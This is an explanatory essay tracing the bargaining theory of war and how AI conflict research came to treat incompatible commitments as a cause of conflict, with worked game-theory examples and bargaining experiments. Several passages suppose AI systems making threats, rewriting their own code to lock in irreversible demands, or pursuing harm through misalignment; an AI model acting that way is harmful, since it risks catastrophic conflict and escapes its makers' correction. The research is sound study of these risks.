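# Incompatible bargaining commitments as a cause of conflict beyond the three rationalist explanations for war

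## Why rational opponents would ever fight: the three standard explanations

Two parties to a dispute have made incompatible commitments when each has bound itself to a demand and no outcome can satisfy both. Unless one backs out, they end up in conflict, even though both would have preferred some settlements to fighting. Since 2019, researchers who study conflict between AI systems have treated this as a separate cause of conflict, alongside three that political scientists had already identified for wars between states: private information, the inability to commit to a deal, and stakes that the parties cannot divide. All of these belong to the bargaining theory of war, which treats war as a failed negotiation.

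War destroys lives, money and often part of what the two sides are fighting over. If they could agree beforehand on roughly the result that the war would bring, they could avoid these losses. Some wars happen because leaders are irrational, and some because the leaders who order them do not bear the losses themselves. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) accepted that both matter but set them aside to ask why two states would fight if each acted as a single rational agent and took the losses into account.

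### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B wins all of it with probability 0.4. Fighting costs A 0.1 and B 0.15, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. These payoffs are the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no deal. A does better than war with any share above 0.5. B does better than war with any share above 0.25, which means A's share must be below 0.75. Both sides therefore do better than war under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75, and these divisions form the bargaining range.

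In Fearon's general version, A wins with probability p, the costs of war are cA and cB, and the bargaining range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is cA + cB, here 0.25, which is the value a war would destroy. The range therefore exists because fighting is costly, and it widens as the costs rise. These costs are measured relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other count as having high costs even if neither expects much damage.

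Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when no other feasible outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. War is inefficient because a peaceful split of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B gives both sides more than the 0.5 and 0.25 they would get from fighting. Every peaceful division of the whole prize is efficient, even one that gives A 0.99, because giving one side more would mean giving the other less. Efficiency therefore provides no basis for choosing among these divisions.

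This simple result shows why some familiar explanations of war fail. Many accounts explain war by the attacker's expected gain. Suppose A holds 0.3 of the territory and war is worth 0.5 to it. B would rather give up another 0.3 and keep 0.4 than fight for an average of 0.25, and A would rather accept the resulting 0.6 than fight, so A's expected gain from attacking does not explain why they would fight. The argument from anarchy, that wars occur because no world government prevents them, has the same flaw. Anarchy permits war but does not by itself explain why two states pass up a deal that is better for both.

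Fearon's argument requires three assumptions: there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the parties can divide the prize as finely as they wish. The remaining explanations have to identify something that stops the parties from finding or keeping a deal they both prefer to war.

### Private information

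A range is of little use to parties who do not know where it ends. In Fearon's simplest game A makes a single demand, and B either gives in or fights. Suppose A cannot tell whether a war would cost B 0.15 or 0.35. The most that B would concede is then either 0.75 or 0.95. Demanding 0.75 is safe. Demanding 0.95 gets A more if B's costs are high, and gets A a war worth 0.5 if they are low. If A puts the chance of high costs at 0.7, the bold demand is worth 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815 on average, which is better than 0.75, and A rationally accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. (The bold demand pays whenever A thinks high costs more than about 56 per cent likely.)

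Asking B how much it would lose in a war does not help A, because B would say its losses would be small whether or not that were true. Fearon proved that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces and the risk of war does not change. B can make its claim believable by doing something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but such a step is convincing largely because it raises the risk of war.

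The July crisis of 1914 is one of Fearon's cases. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Jagow, cabled his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia had reason to issue it even without meaning to fight. Meanwhile, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how firmly Germany backed Austria to avoid looking like the aggressor. That may be why the British foreign secretary saw the need for a stronger warning only on 29 July, when backing down had become much harder.

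Private information about military strength works similarly, but a state that reveals its war plans to prove its strength may lose the advantage those plans gave it.

### The inability to commit

Two states can also fight even when they know everything about each other's strength and costs and agree on where the range lies, because one would later have reason to break any deal. Fearon's main example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one.

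Suppose A and B divide the prize again every year, and each year counts for 0.9 of the year before, so that holding the whole prize for ever is worth 10 today. A war settles ownership for good. A's chance of winning one is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.9 next year and stay there. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.15 = 3.85. If B waits, A will be able to limit it to 0.085 a year from next year on, the least B would accept rather than fight at those odds. B therefore attacks now, because even if A handed over the entire prize this year as compensation, B's total from waiting would be only about 1.77.

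Both sides would prefer splitting the prize 60 to 40 every year to fighting now. The split would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, against 5.9 and 3.85 from an immediate war. A would willingly promise this split, but B knows that A would do better next year by demanding more and that no court could stop it. Fearon points out that B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, even if it does not fear a future attack.

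A large advantage to striking first also creates a commitment problem. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first and only 0.45 by waiting for B to attack, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking, while B will refrain only if A's share is at most 0.60. No division satisfies both conditions, so none is self-enforcing, even though many would leave both sides better off than war.

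Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, in good part because it did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and war followed. Fearon claims only that this problem may have led or contributed to a war that both sides clearly wished to avoid.

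### Indivisible stakes, and Powell's reply

If the whole prize must go to either A or B, A's share is either 1 or 0. Neither lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so either outcome would leave one side preferring to fight. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian war.

Fearon never put much weight on indivisible issues as a cause of war. Most disputes have many dimensions, so a state that yields on one can take money or a concession on another. If that isn't possible, the parties can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternate as king every few years, and the idea would have been unworkable domestically. Fearon argues that this obstacle comes from domestic politics and convention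 rather than from the nature of a throne.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) used the lottery as a general objection to treating indivisibility as a separate explanation of war. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but with losses from fighting. If A and B instead hold a draw that gives A the prize with probability 0.6, A's expected payoff is 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would get from war, and B's is 0.4 instead of 0.25. Both therefore prefer the draw to war, but whoever loses it holds nothing and can still start a war worth 0.5 to A or 0.25 to B. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties money only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. The obstacle is therefore the inability to commit to the result, and Powell concludes that there are two rationalist explanations of war instead of three.

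This seems logically right, provided that both sides accept the odds. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, makes that condition explicit with a hypothetical case in which the two sides award the territory according to one simulated war, run on a simulator they both trust. Clifton likewise keeps commitment and information as the plausible causes and drops indivisibility. The list of three is still taught, however. *Conflict*, a section of an AI safety textbook, includes indivisibility alongside power shifts and incentives to misrepresent.

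### Which deal?

In the game of Chicken two drivers race towards each other, and each can either swerve or dare the other by driving on. Clifton uses these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A dares** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is an equilibrium for A to dare and B to swerve, because A would drop from 1 to 0 by swerving and B would drop from −1 to −10 by daring. The reverse is also an equilibrium, for the same reasons. In a third equilibrium, each driver dares with probability 0.1, and they crash one time in a hundred. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain by daring instead.

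In the game of Chicken, a crash is not an equilibrium, but two sensible drivers can still crash without either choosing at random. Each dares because they expect the other to swerve. Both are playing their part in an equilibrium, but not the same one. Game theorists use "equilibrium selection" for the question of how players come to settle on the same equilibrium, and "miscoordination" for the failure to do so.

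The same question arises in the bargaining range, but with far more than two possible divisions. Both sides would prefer giving A a share of either 0.70 or 0.55 to fighting a war. A prefers 0.70 and B prefers 0.55, and the winning probability of 0.6 and costs of 0.1 and 0.15 give no reason to choose one over the other. Economists have devised rules for picking one division, called bargaining solutions, but Fearon's model does not include one.

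Fearon did assume an order of moves in 1995. When A knows B's costs and makes the only demand, A "does best to push the outcome" just up to B's limit. In the example, A takes 0.75 and B gets 0.25, which is no more than B would have got from war. A gets this much only because it makes the one offer. If B made the offer instead, the same reasoning would give A 0.5.

In the 1995 article, Fearon briefly considers coordination as a cause of war and dismisses it. His example is a stag hunt, a game in which neither state wants to attack unless it expects the other to. He thought it "farfetched" that two states would fail to reach the peaceful equilibrium if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. This is persuasive for a stag hunt, because both states rank peace first and neither gains by misleading the other about its plans. But A and B rank the deals in the bargaining range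 in opposite orders, so his point does not extend to bargaining without further argument.

Three years later, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) took up the choice among deals directly. He defines a bargaining problem as a situation with several self-enforcing agreements that all parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. Chicken is a minimal model of it. In Fearon's larger model, two states can implement only two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each holds out at a cost, hoping the other will concede. Even though both know all the payoffs, there are equilibria in which they wait, because neither knows when the other will give up. In one worked case, where the states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the worst equilibrium has about a 37 per cent chance of a standoff longer than a year. The more the states care about the future,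 the longer they hold out, because the better deal is then worth more.

Fearon noted limits to this argument. States can usually propose compromises, and in models where they have full information and can make any offer, they typically agree at once. An obvious compromise might also speed up agreement. The loss in this model is delay, which either state can end at any moment by conceding.

Powell mentions in a footnote that Fearon had privately suggested coordination problems as another approach to the puzzle. In these games there are several equilibria, some of which involve costly fighting. One example is Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003), a model in which fully informed states may fight. Powell thought this explanation was weak without a convincing theory of equilibrium selection, which would have to explain why rational states would play an equilibrium that is worse for both. But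 A and B would need the same missing theory to know whether to settle at 0.55 or 0.70.

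## How AI conflict research came to add incompatible commitments

Powell expressed doubt in 2006 about coordination as a cause of war. The idea that rational parties might fight because they had settled on different deals reappeared in 2019, in writing about AI that drew more on decision theory than on the study of war. Incompatible commitments were at first mentioned only in passing, in several places and under several names, and no document from 2019 added them as a fourth cause to Fearon's three. They were not listed as a separate cause until March 2021, in a list of five that did not include indivisibility.

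### Scattered beginnings, 2019 and 2020

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) named situations in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. The post appeared in August on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers publish informal work. Most of it explains why parties rush to commit, but a shorter passage concerns commitments that two parties make "in ignorance of each other". These can lock in a disaster for both, as when both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree slightly about which demands count as bullying, and that go to war when they meet many years later.

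Kokotajlo's post grew out of a debate about "updateless" agents, which choose a policy in advance and keep to it whatever they learn later. It does not connect the problem to Fearon or to the bargaining theory of war, and it does not use the phrase "incompatible commitments". Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and credited Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with having already described the danger. He first dated that discussion to 2016, then corrected the date to 2009. He called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, and ended by saying he was not certain the problem was a big one. By September 2020 he thought it was one of the most important things to be thinking about.

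Clifton's research agenda combined the two literatures a few months later. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, began posting it in instalments in December 2019 and published it in full in January 2020. In a preface, the Center said it was especially worried that powerful AI systems, or people using them, might make threats against altruistic values.

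The agenda's introduction contains only one hint of a new cause. Clifton remarks that "uncoordinated equilibrium selection" can end in a crash in the game of Chicken. Shortly afterwards, Clifton lists Fearon's three causes, under the labels credibility, incomplete information and indivisible stakes, and then sets indivisibility aside.

In section 2.2, Clifton applies Kokotajlo's commitment races to AI systems and their human overseers, who may want to commit early to carrying out a threat if the other side refuses their demands. In section 4, on peaceful bargaining, Clifton points out that there may be many cooperative equilibria, so even rational agents may need some extra mechanism to avoid "conflict arising from the selection of different equilibria". Section 4.1 opens with "two standard explanations" for war, private information and the inability to commit. Clifton only later adds "another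 form of cooperation failure", in which both sides commit at once to strategies that end with someone carrying out a catastrophic threat.

Section 4.2 illustrates this with a numerical example in which a threatener demands resources from a target. If the target gives in, the threatener gains 5 and the target loses 5. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the threatener loses 2 and the target loses 10. Without a threat, both get 0. In one equilibrium, the threatener makes the threat and the target gives in. In another, the target is committed to refusing and the threatener makes no threat. But if the threatener expects the target to give in, and the target expects its commitment to deter the threatener, the threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and they lose 2 and 10 respectively.

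By January 2020 Clifton had described incompatible commitments as a cause of conflict several times, but had not included them in a list of causes. This may be because the introduction summarises what Fearon and Powell had argued about war, while the later sections collect open problems about AI.

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, April 2020) called part of the problem the "equilibrium selection problem." The players in this post are AI developers, and each makes its move by releasing an AI agent to act on its behalf. Ideally, the agents would produce results that all the developers consider fair, and no developer would gain by releasing a different agent. The problem is that many combinations of agents may meet these conditions. Two teams could each train a population of agents to behave fairly among themselves, and the two populations could still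 clash when they met because they had settled on different equilibria.

The "prior selection problem" in the title concerns private information. If a threatener thinks its threat looks credible but the target thinks it is a bluff, the target may refuse and the threatener may carry out the threat. Clifton thus separated disagreement about which deal to choose from disagreement about the facts, but the post still did not list the causes of conflict.

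### An entry of its own

The list came in March 2021. In an overview called *CLR's recent work on multi-agent systems*, the Center on Long-Term Risk named five factors that might lead intelligent agents into conflict:

- uncertainty about each other's resolve or ability to win a fight, together with reasons to misrepresent them;
- inability to commit credibly to a negotiated agreement;
- unreliable observation of the other side's actions, so that agents punish violations that never happened;
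- incompatible commitments;
- lack of interest in finding an agreement, or a wish to harm the other side for its own sake.

The Center's list explained incompatible commitments only by comparing them to a game of Chicken in which neither driver swerves. Its example of unreliable observation was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system wrongly reported a nuclear launch. The Center thought a wish to do harm could come from a failure of alignment, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend. The other four factors could lead to catastrophe even between systems that did what their makers intended.

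The Center also used the term more broadly than the image of two discarded steering wheels suggests, counting the equilibrium selection problem as a case of incompatible commitments. Two agents with different standards for an acceptable agreement would therefore qualify, apparently even if neither had announced a demand. In one experiment the Center described, AI agents trained separately by the same method cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a single obvious way to cooperate. However, they often suffered avoidable losses in a repeated game where two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

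Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) then gave a shorter list in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human capabilities or better). The post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* names three main causes of costly conflict: private information with incentives not to disclose it, inability to commit credibly to a peaceful settlement, and miscoordination. Incompatible commitments are no longer listed separately but are given as a "central example" of miscoordination. In this case, each agent binds itself to accept only certain settlements, without knowing what the other will bind itself to.

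In a footnote, Clifton and colleagues compared this list with Fearon's. They wrote that Fearon assumes agents will coordinate on an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists, whereas they assume only that each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, which may be wrong about what the other will do.

Scholars of war speak of a "commitment problem" when states cannot bind themselves to a deal, whereas incompatible commitments arise because agents can bind themselves. To avoid confusion, Clifton and colleagues renamed the older cause the "commitment inability problem" in another footnote. The distinction matters in practice because a technology that makes promises more credible could make it easier both to keep a peace deal and to get stuck with clashing demands.

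Clifton and colleagues give their full list of six causes in an appendix. It adds indivisible stakes that the agents cannot award by lottery, agents that coordinate on an inefficient equilibrium although a better one is available, and agents that avoid cooperating because they fear the other side punishes cooperators. They consider the last two unlikely. They argue informally that the six causes cover every way rational agents could reach an outcome worse for all of them than some alternative. Including indivisibility seems to conflict with their footnote on Fearon, where they claim that rational agents who fight over an indivisible prize are not acting inefficiently.

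The lists compare as follows:

| Cause | Fearon, 1995 | Clifton, January 2020 | Center on Long-Term Risk, March 2021 | Clifton and colleagues, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | listed | listed | listed | listed |
| Inability to commit | listed | listed | listed | listed |
| Indivisible stakes | listed | listed, then set aside | absent | appendix only |
| Incompatible commitments | absent | outside the list | listed | under miscoordination |
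| Unreliable observation | absent | absent | listed | absent |
| Hostile preferences | absent | absent | listed | treated separately |

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, about changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies. In the introduction, the Center briefly describes what AI systems could gain from credible commitments, then warns that these might also let several parties "lock in incompatible demands". It gives this warning without listing the causes of conflict. In its example, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each takes some time to verify what the other has done, and both may lock in the demand during that delay. The Center was planning research on the problem, including tests of whether current AI models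 endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer options.

### Outside the Center

All of these texts except Kokotajlo's post came from one organisation, and Clifton wrote or co-wrote at least three of them. Other writers on AI and conflict have been slower to adopt the idea.

The textbook section *Conflict* applies the older list of three causes to AI agents, so it includes issue indivisibility, which Powell and Clifton rejected, and omits incompatible commitments, which Clifton added. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper that applies the bargaining model to a war between people and artificial general intelligence, has only two categories of cause, information failures and commitment problems. It argues that information failures are especially likely in such a conflict because AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and they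 may analyse the same information differently from people.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, is harder to classify. Clifton was one of its organisers, though not all of its many authors endorse every claim. The report sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It defines miscoordination as a failure between agents with the same goal, or very nearly the same, and conflict as any inefficient outcome between agents with partly different goals. Two agents that each demand 60 per cent of a resource want different things, so their clash counts as conflict. Three years earlier, Clifton and colleagues had used the same clash as their central example of miscoordination.

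Hammond and colleagues illustrate their sense of the word with a driving experiment. They trained one language model on the American rule of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Either rule works if everyone follows it, and a driver who only wants to let the ambulance through has no reason to insist on one side. This kind of failure is therefore much easier to fix than a dispute over shares, where any rule that settles the matter gives one party less than another rule would.

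The report has no separate entry for incompatible commitments, but parts of the idea appear in at least three places. In discussing remedies for conflict, Hammond and colleagues call the existence of many possible solutions "one possible cause of conflict", since the parties may make inconsistent demands. In the section on information, they attribute incompatible demands to private information, because an agent that is unsure about its counterpart has to trade better terms against a higher risk of refusal. In the section on commitment and trust, they cite Kokotajlo and warn that incompatible commitments could lead to a "commitment race". His post has the reverse emphasis, with the race producing the incompatible commitments.

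Their terminology isn't quite consistent either. They describe safe Pareto improvements as a way to avoid miscoordination in "mixed-motive settings", where goals partly differ. This is close to the 2022 usage and hard to reconcile with their own definition. Elsewhere they name "strategic uncertainty" and the inability to commit as two widely recognised causes of costly conflict, and cite Fearon. But Fearon's cause was private information about strength and resolve, and in his account a state can be uncertain about both and still reason correctly about what each type of opponent would do.

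This wording affects which remedies look promising. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they warn that greater capability may make conflict worse. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, adopts their three categories. It treats miscoordination as a technical failure that shared standards, conventions and better error handling can reduce. It attributes conflict and collusion to agents doing what serves their own goals, whatever their safety training. A reader who assumed the 2022 meaning of "miscoordination" would wrongly conclude from this paper that better communication protocols should resolve incompatible commitments.

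The clash of demands does not fit either description well. Each side commits because it expects to gain, the sort of motive that *Institutional AI* associates with conflict. But each also guessed wrong about the other and would have chosen differently had it guessed right, which looks more like a coordination error.

### What scholars of war already had

Most of the ideas came from older work. Clifton cites Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on how commitments become credible, a 1971 review by Snyder of how the game of Chicken had been used to study international politics, and research on bargaining with binding commitments going back to a 1953 paper by John Nash. Clifton and colleagues also cite the economists Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, who showed in 2003 that agents who would rather punish for ever than accept another settlement can survive in a population when more rational behaviour has disadvantages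 of its own. Two such agents who want different settlements would act as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither would have chosen to make one.

Fearon and Powell were already familiar with the idea that coordination problems might explain war. In Fearon's 1998 model and in Slantchev's, however, the costly outcome is an equilibrium. The players know each other's strategies, even if chance decides when one of them gives way. Powell could therefore ask why rational states would play an equilibrium that is worse for both. Clifton and colleagues share some of his doubt. Of the six items on their list, they think two are unlikely, including coordination on an inefficient equilibrium.

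Their main case avoids Powell's question because the agents are not playing the same equilibrium. Each acts on one that would have worked if the other had acted on it too. This seems to be the real theoretical novelty in the AI texts, but once expectations no longer have to match, suitable guesses on each side can explain a great many clashes, including ones that never happen. The theory then needs an account of which guesses are likely, and Clifton and colleagues argue only that such a clash is possible between rational agents. Hammond and colleagues raise a more basic doubt in a footnote. They call it contentious to describe agents as "selecting" among equilibria at all, although they think the difficulty of reaching one particular outcome among several remains under other descriptions.

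The other difference is how firmly the parties can bind themselves. The states in Fearon's 1998 model can always back down. Kokotajlo argues that people can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI system might make one by altering its own code. If two systems have committed themselves to different settlements this way, they may learn of the mistake too late for either to concede.

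## Many possible agreements and rival rules for choosing one

When many deals would suit both sides better than fighting, people often choose among them by appealing to fairness. Bargaining solutions express several ideas of fairness as exact rules. These rules mostly give the same answer in simple cases, but when their answers differ, two negotiators who each follow a respectable rule can together demand more than there is to share.

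### Why bargaining games have so many equilibria

In the simplest bargaining game, which the mathematician John Nash devised, both sides name the share they want at the same moment. If the two demands fit within the prize, each side gets what it asked for. If they don't, both sides get their disagreement payoffs. Suppose A and B play this game over the territory from the earlier example, where war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. If A demands 0.70 and B demands 0.30, neither can gain by changing its demand alone, because asking for less would get it less and asking for more would start a war. The same holds for 0.55 and 0.45, and for every other division in the bargaining range. Each of them is an equilibrium. (So is the case in which both demand the whole prize and fight, since neither can prevent the war alone except by accepting nothing.)

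Parties that meet repeatedly have even more possible agreements to choose from. The folk theorem covers games that the same players repeat with no known end. If the players care enough about the future, almost any average payoffs that the game allows can arise in an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did.

Threats sustain such patterns. In a single round of the earlier game of Chicken, both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium. Now suppose they play every day, and each plans to swerve until the other dares, then dare every day after that. If B dares once, B gains 1 that day. From then on A always dares, and the best B can do is swerve and lose 1 a day. B therefore gains nothing overall by daring, as long as B values each day at least half as much as the day before. Both drivers swerving every day is now an equilibrium, but so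 are many other patterns, including one in which A always dares and B always swerves.

In the 2020 post on equilibrium selection, Clifton illustrated the problem with an asymmetric version of Chicken. When player 1 swerves and player 2 dares, player 1 loses 1.5 and player 2 gains 2. When player 2 swerves and player 1 dares, player 1 gains 5 and player 2 loses 1. If the players take turns swerving, player 1 averages 1.75 a round and player 2 averages 0.5, so player 1 does much better even though taking turns sounds fair. If player 1 swerves twelve times for every seven times that player 2 does, both average about 0.9. Player 2 might ask for still more, arguing that it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it.

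An agent that has learned to take turns has a good equilibrium strategy, and so does an agent that has learned the twelve-to-seven pattern. But if the two play each other, they will sometimes both dare. If each then takes the other's daring for a violation, they will punish each other for a long time.

Many outcomes also remain possible when each side is uncertain about the other's costs. In *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) studied the kind of waiting contest that Fearon used in 1998, but with private information on both sides. They found that it generally has a continuum of equilibria. In some cases these differ in how aggressive one side is relative to the other, which each side would like to settle in its own favour.

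### Four rules for choosing

Call the players' payoffs from a deal u1 and u2, and their disagreement payoffs d1 and d2. Let m1 and m2 be the most that each could get from any deal the other would still accept. The four best-known bargaining solutions are then:

| Rule | The efficient deal it picks |
|---|---|
| Nash | the one with the largest product (u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the one where (u1 − d1) / (u2 − d2) equals (m1 − d1) / (m2 − d2) |
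| Egalitarian | the one where the smaller of u1 − d1 and u2 − d2 is as large as possible |
| Utilitarian | the one with the largest sum u1 + u2 |

Nash's rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule keeps the gains in proportion to the most each side could have gained. The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller gain, and the utilitarian rule maximises the total.

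A peaceful deal saves A and B a combined 0.25, and the most either side could capture is the whole saving. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all split the saving equally, which gives A 0.625 and B 0.375. The utilitarian rule cannot select a division of the territory, because every division adds up to 1. If A and B were both willing to use any of the other three rules, they would agree on the division.

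The rules can give different divisions when the players are less evenly placed. Suppose two players have ten units of something to divide, player 2 has no use for more than five, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's rule gives (5, 5), because 5 × 5 = 25 is more than 6 × 4 = 24 or 7 × 3 = 21. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule divides the units in proportion to the most each player could have hoped for, which is ten for player 1 and five for player 2, so it gives (6.67, 3.33). The egalitarian rule agrees with Nash's. The utilitarian rule again doesn't choose between the two divisions, because both total ten.

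Without the limit on what player 2 can use, both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would give (5, 5). The limit only removes deals that give player 2 more than five, which neither rule had picked. Nash assumed that removing such deals should make no difference. More exactly, if a rule picks a deal from a set, it must pick the same deal from any smaller part of that set that still includes it. Economists call this axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the two rules differ because only Nash's satisfies it.

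Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's independence axiom with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if player 2's options improve while the best player 1 can hope for stays the same, player 2 must not end up with less. Their rule and Nash's share the remaining requirements, that the deal be efficient, that players in identical positions get the same, and that the units used to measure each player's payoffs not affect the deal. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls any rule that meets these requirements "standard". Among standard rules, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity.

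Nash's rule can break monotonicity in a way that looks unfair. Suppose two players can choose a deal worth 7.5 to each, a deal worth 10 to either one and nothing to the other, or a lottery over these. Nash's rule picks 7.5 each. If a deal worth 10 to player 1 and 7 to player 2 also becomes possible, Nash's rule switches to it, because 10 × 7 is more than 7.5 × 7.5. Player 2 loses half a unit, even though the most player 2 could get for any given payoff to player 1 is at least as high as before. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would instead raise both players' payoffs to about 7.7.

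Independence also has critics. Nydegger and Owen (1974) pointed out in *Two-person bargaining* that it is less obvious for two people than for one. A single diner who prefers steak to roast beef should not switch to roast beef on hearing that there is also shrimp. In their example, two members of a gourmet club must order the same dish to get a discount. One prefers steak to roast beef and roast beef to shrimp, and the other has the reverse order. With only steak and roast beef on the menu, they might well settle on steak. Once shrimp is available, roast beef is the compromise, even though neither of them orders the shrimp.

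Fifty years later, economists still have not agreed on a rule. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a family of solutions between Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. These may be useful to an arbitrator, but they give two parties who have to pick a rule separately even more rules to choose from.

### When disagreement about fairness leads to a clash

In the ten-unit example, if player 1 insists on Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and player 2 insists on Nash's, player 1 claims 6.67 and player 2 claims 5. The claims total 11.67, so both players get nothing if neither backs down. If they swap rules, player 1 claims 5 and player 2 claims 3.33. They disagree about fairness as much as before, but their claims total only 8.33, so they don't fight. When parties are dividing something up, disagreement about fairness can lead to conflict only if each side holds the rule that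 favours it.

This is also the more likely direction, at least if the parties choose their rules knowing what they stand to gain. Two parties who each honestly believe in their own rule will make the same demands as two who picked theirs cynically. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann 2022), a thesis on learning agents, gives this pair of rules as an example of how cooperation could fail even if everyone's payoffs were completely transparent.

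The existence of rival rules does not show how far people disagree about them in practice. Nydegger and Owen gave ten pairs of students a dollar to divide, with one student in each pair limited to 60 cents. This is almost the ten-unit example with real money. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule predicts 37.5 cents for the student with the limit and 62.5 cents for the other. All ten pairs split the dollar equally, as Nash's rule predicts.

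Nydegger and Owen then gave another ten pairs 60 poker chips per pair to divide, with each chip worth 2 cents to one student and 1 cent to the other. Both rules predict 30 chips each, worth 60 cents to the first student and 30 cents to the second. All ten pairs instead gave the first student 20 chips and the second 40, so each received 40 cents. The egalitarian rule, applied to money, fits all of these students' choices. But they were strangers talking across a table about very small sums, and an even split of the money was the obvious proposal.

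In a larger experiment, people took up whichever rule they had practised. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, had groups of twelve people play Nash's demand game for lottery tickets, with possible payoffs arranged so that the four rules gave clearly different answers:

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 |
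| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 | 2.1 |

Each group first played ten practice rounds against computer opponents whose demands drifted towards one of the four divisions. When the members then played one another, they started close to the division they had practised. Over the next 40 rounds, the groups that had started from the egalitarian and utilitarian divisions moved away from them. All the groups ended up roughly where the game's exact equilibria lay, in a small region around the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions. When members were asked afterwards what was fair, the typical answer was close to the division their group had ended up with.

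Trial and error narrowed the choice, which could be encouraging, but this depended partly on the experiment's design. Binmore and colleagues had blurred the limit on what the two players could jointly claim, so that slightly excessive demands sometimes succeeded. Nash had shown that with such blurring, only deals near his own solution remain equilibria. Players also saw what their possible partners had last demanded, and a display helped them find their best reply. Two AI systems meeting for the first time in a serious dispute would not have practiced with each other in this way.

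The groups never played each other. If a player 1 with utilitarian practice had met a player 2 with egalitarian practice, they would have demanded about 9.9 and 4.1, well beyond even the blurred limit, and both would have got nothing. An egalitarian player 1 and a utilitarian player 2 would have demanded 4.1 and 2.1, agreed at once, and left a good deal unclaimed.

### Agents that trained apart

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) ran what appears to be the first test of this kind with learning agents. Earlier researchers had trained agents to negotiate, but had not studied how those agents bargained with partners they had never trained with. Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where two separately trained systems have learned inconsistent rules for choosing among deals that benefit both.

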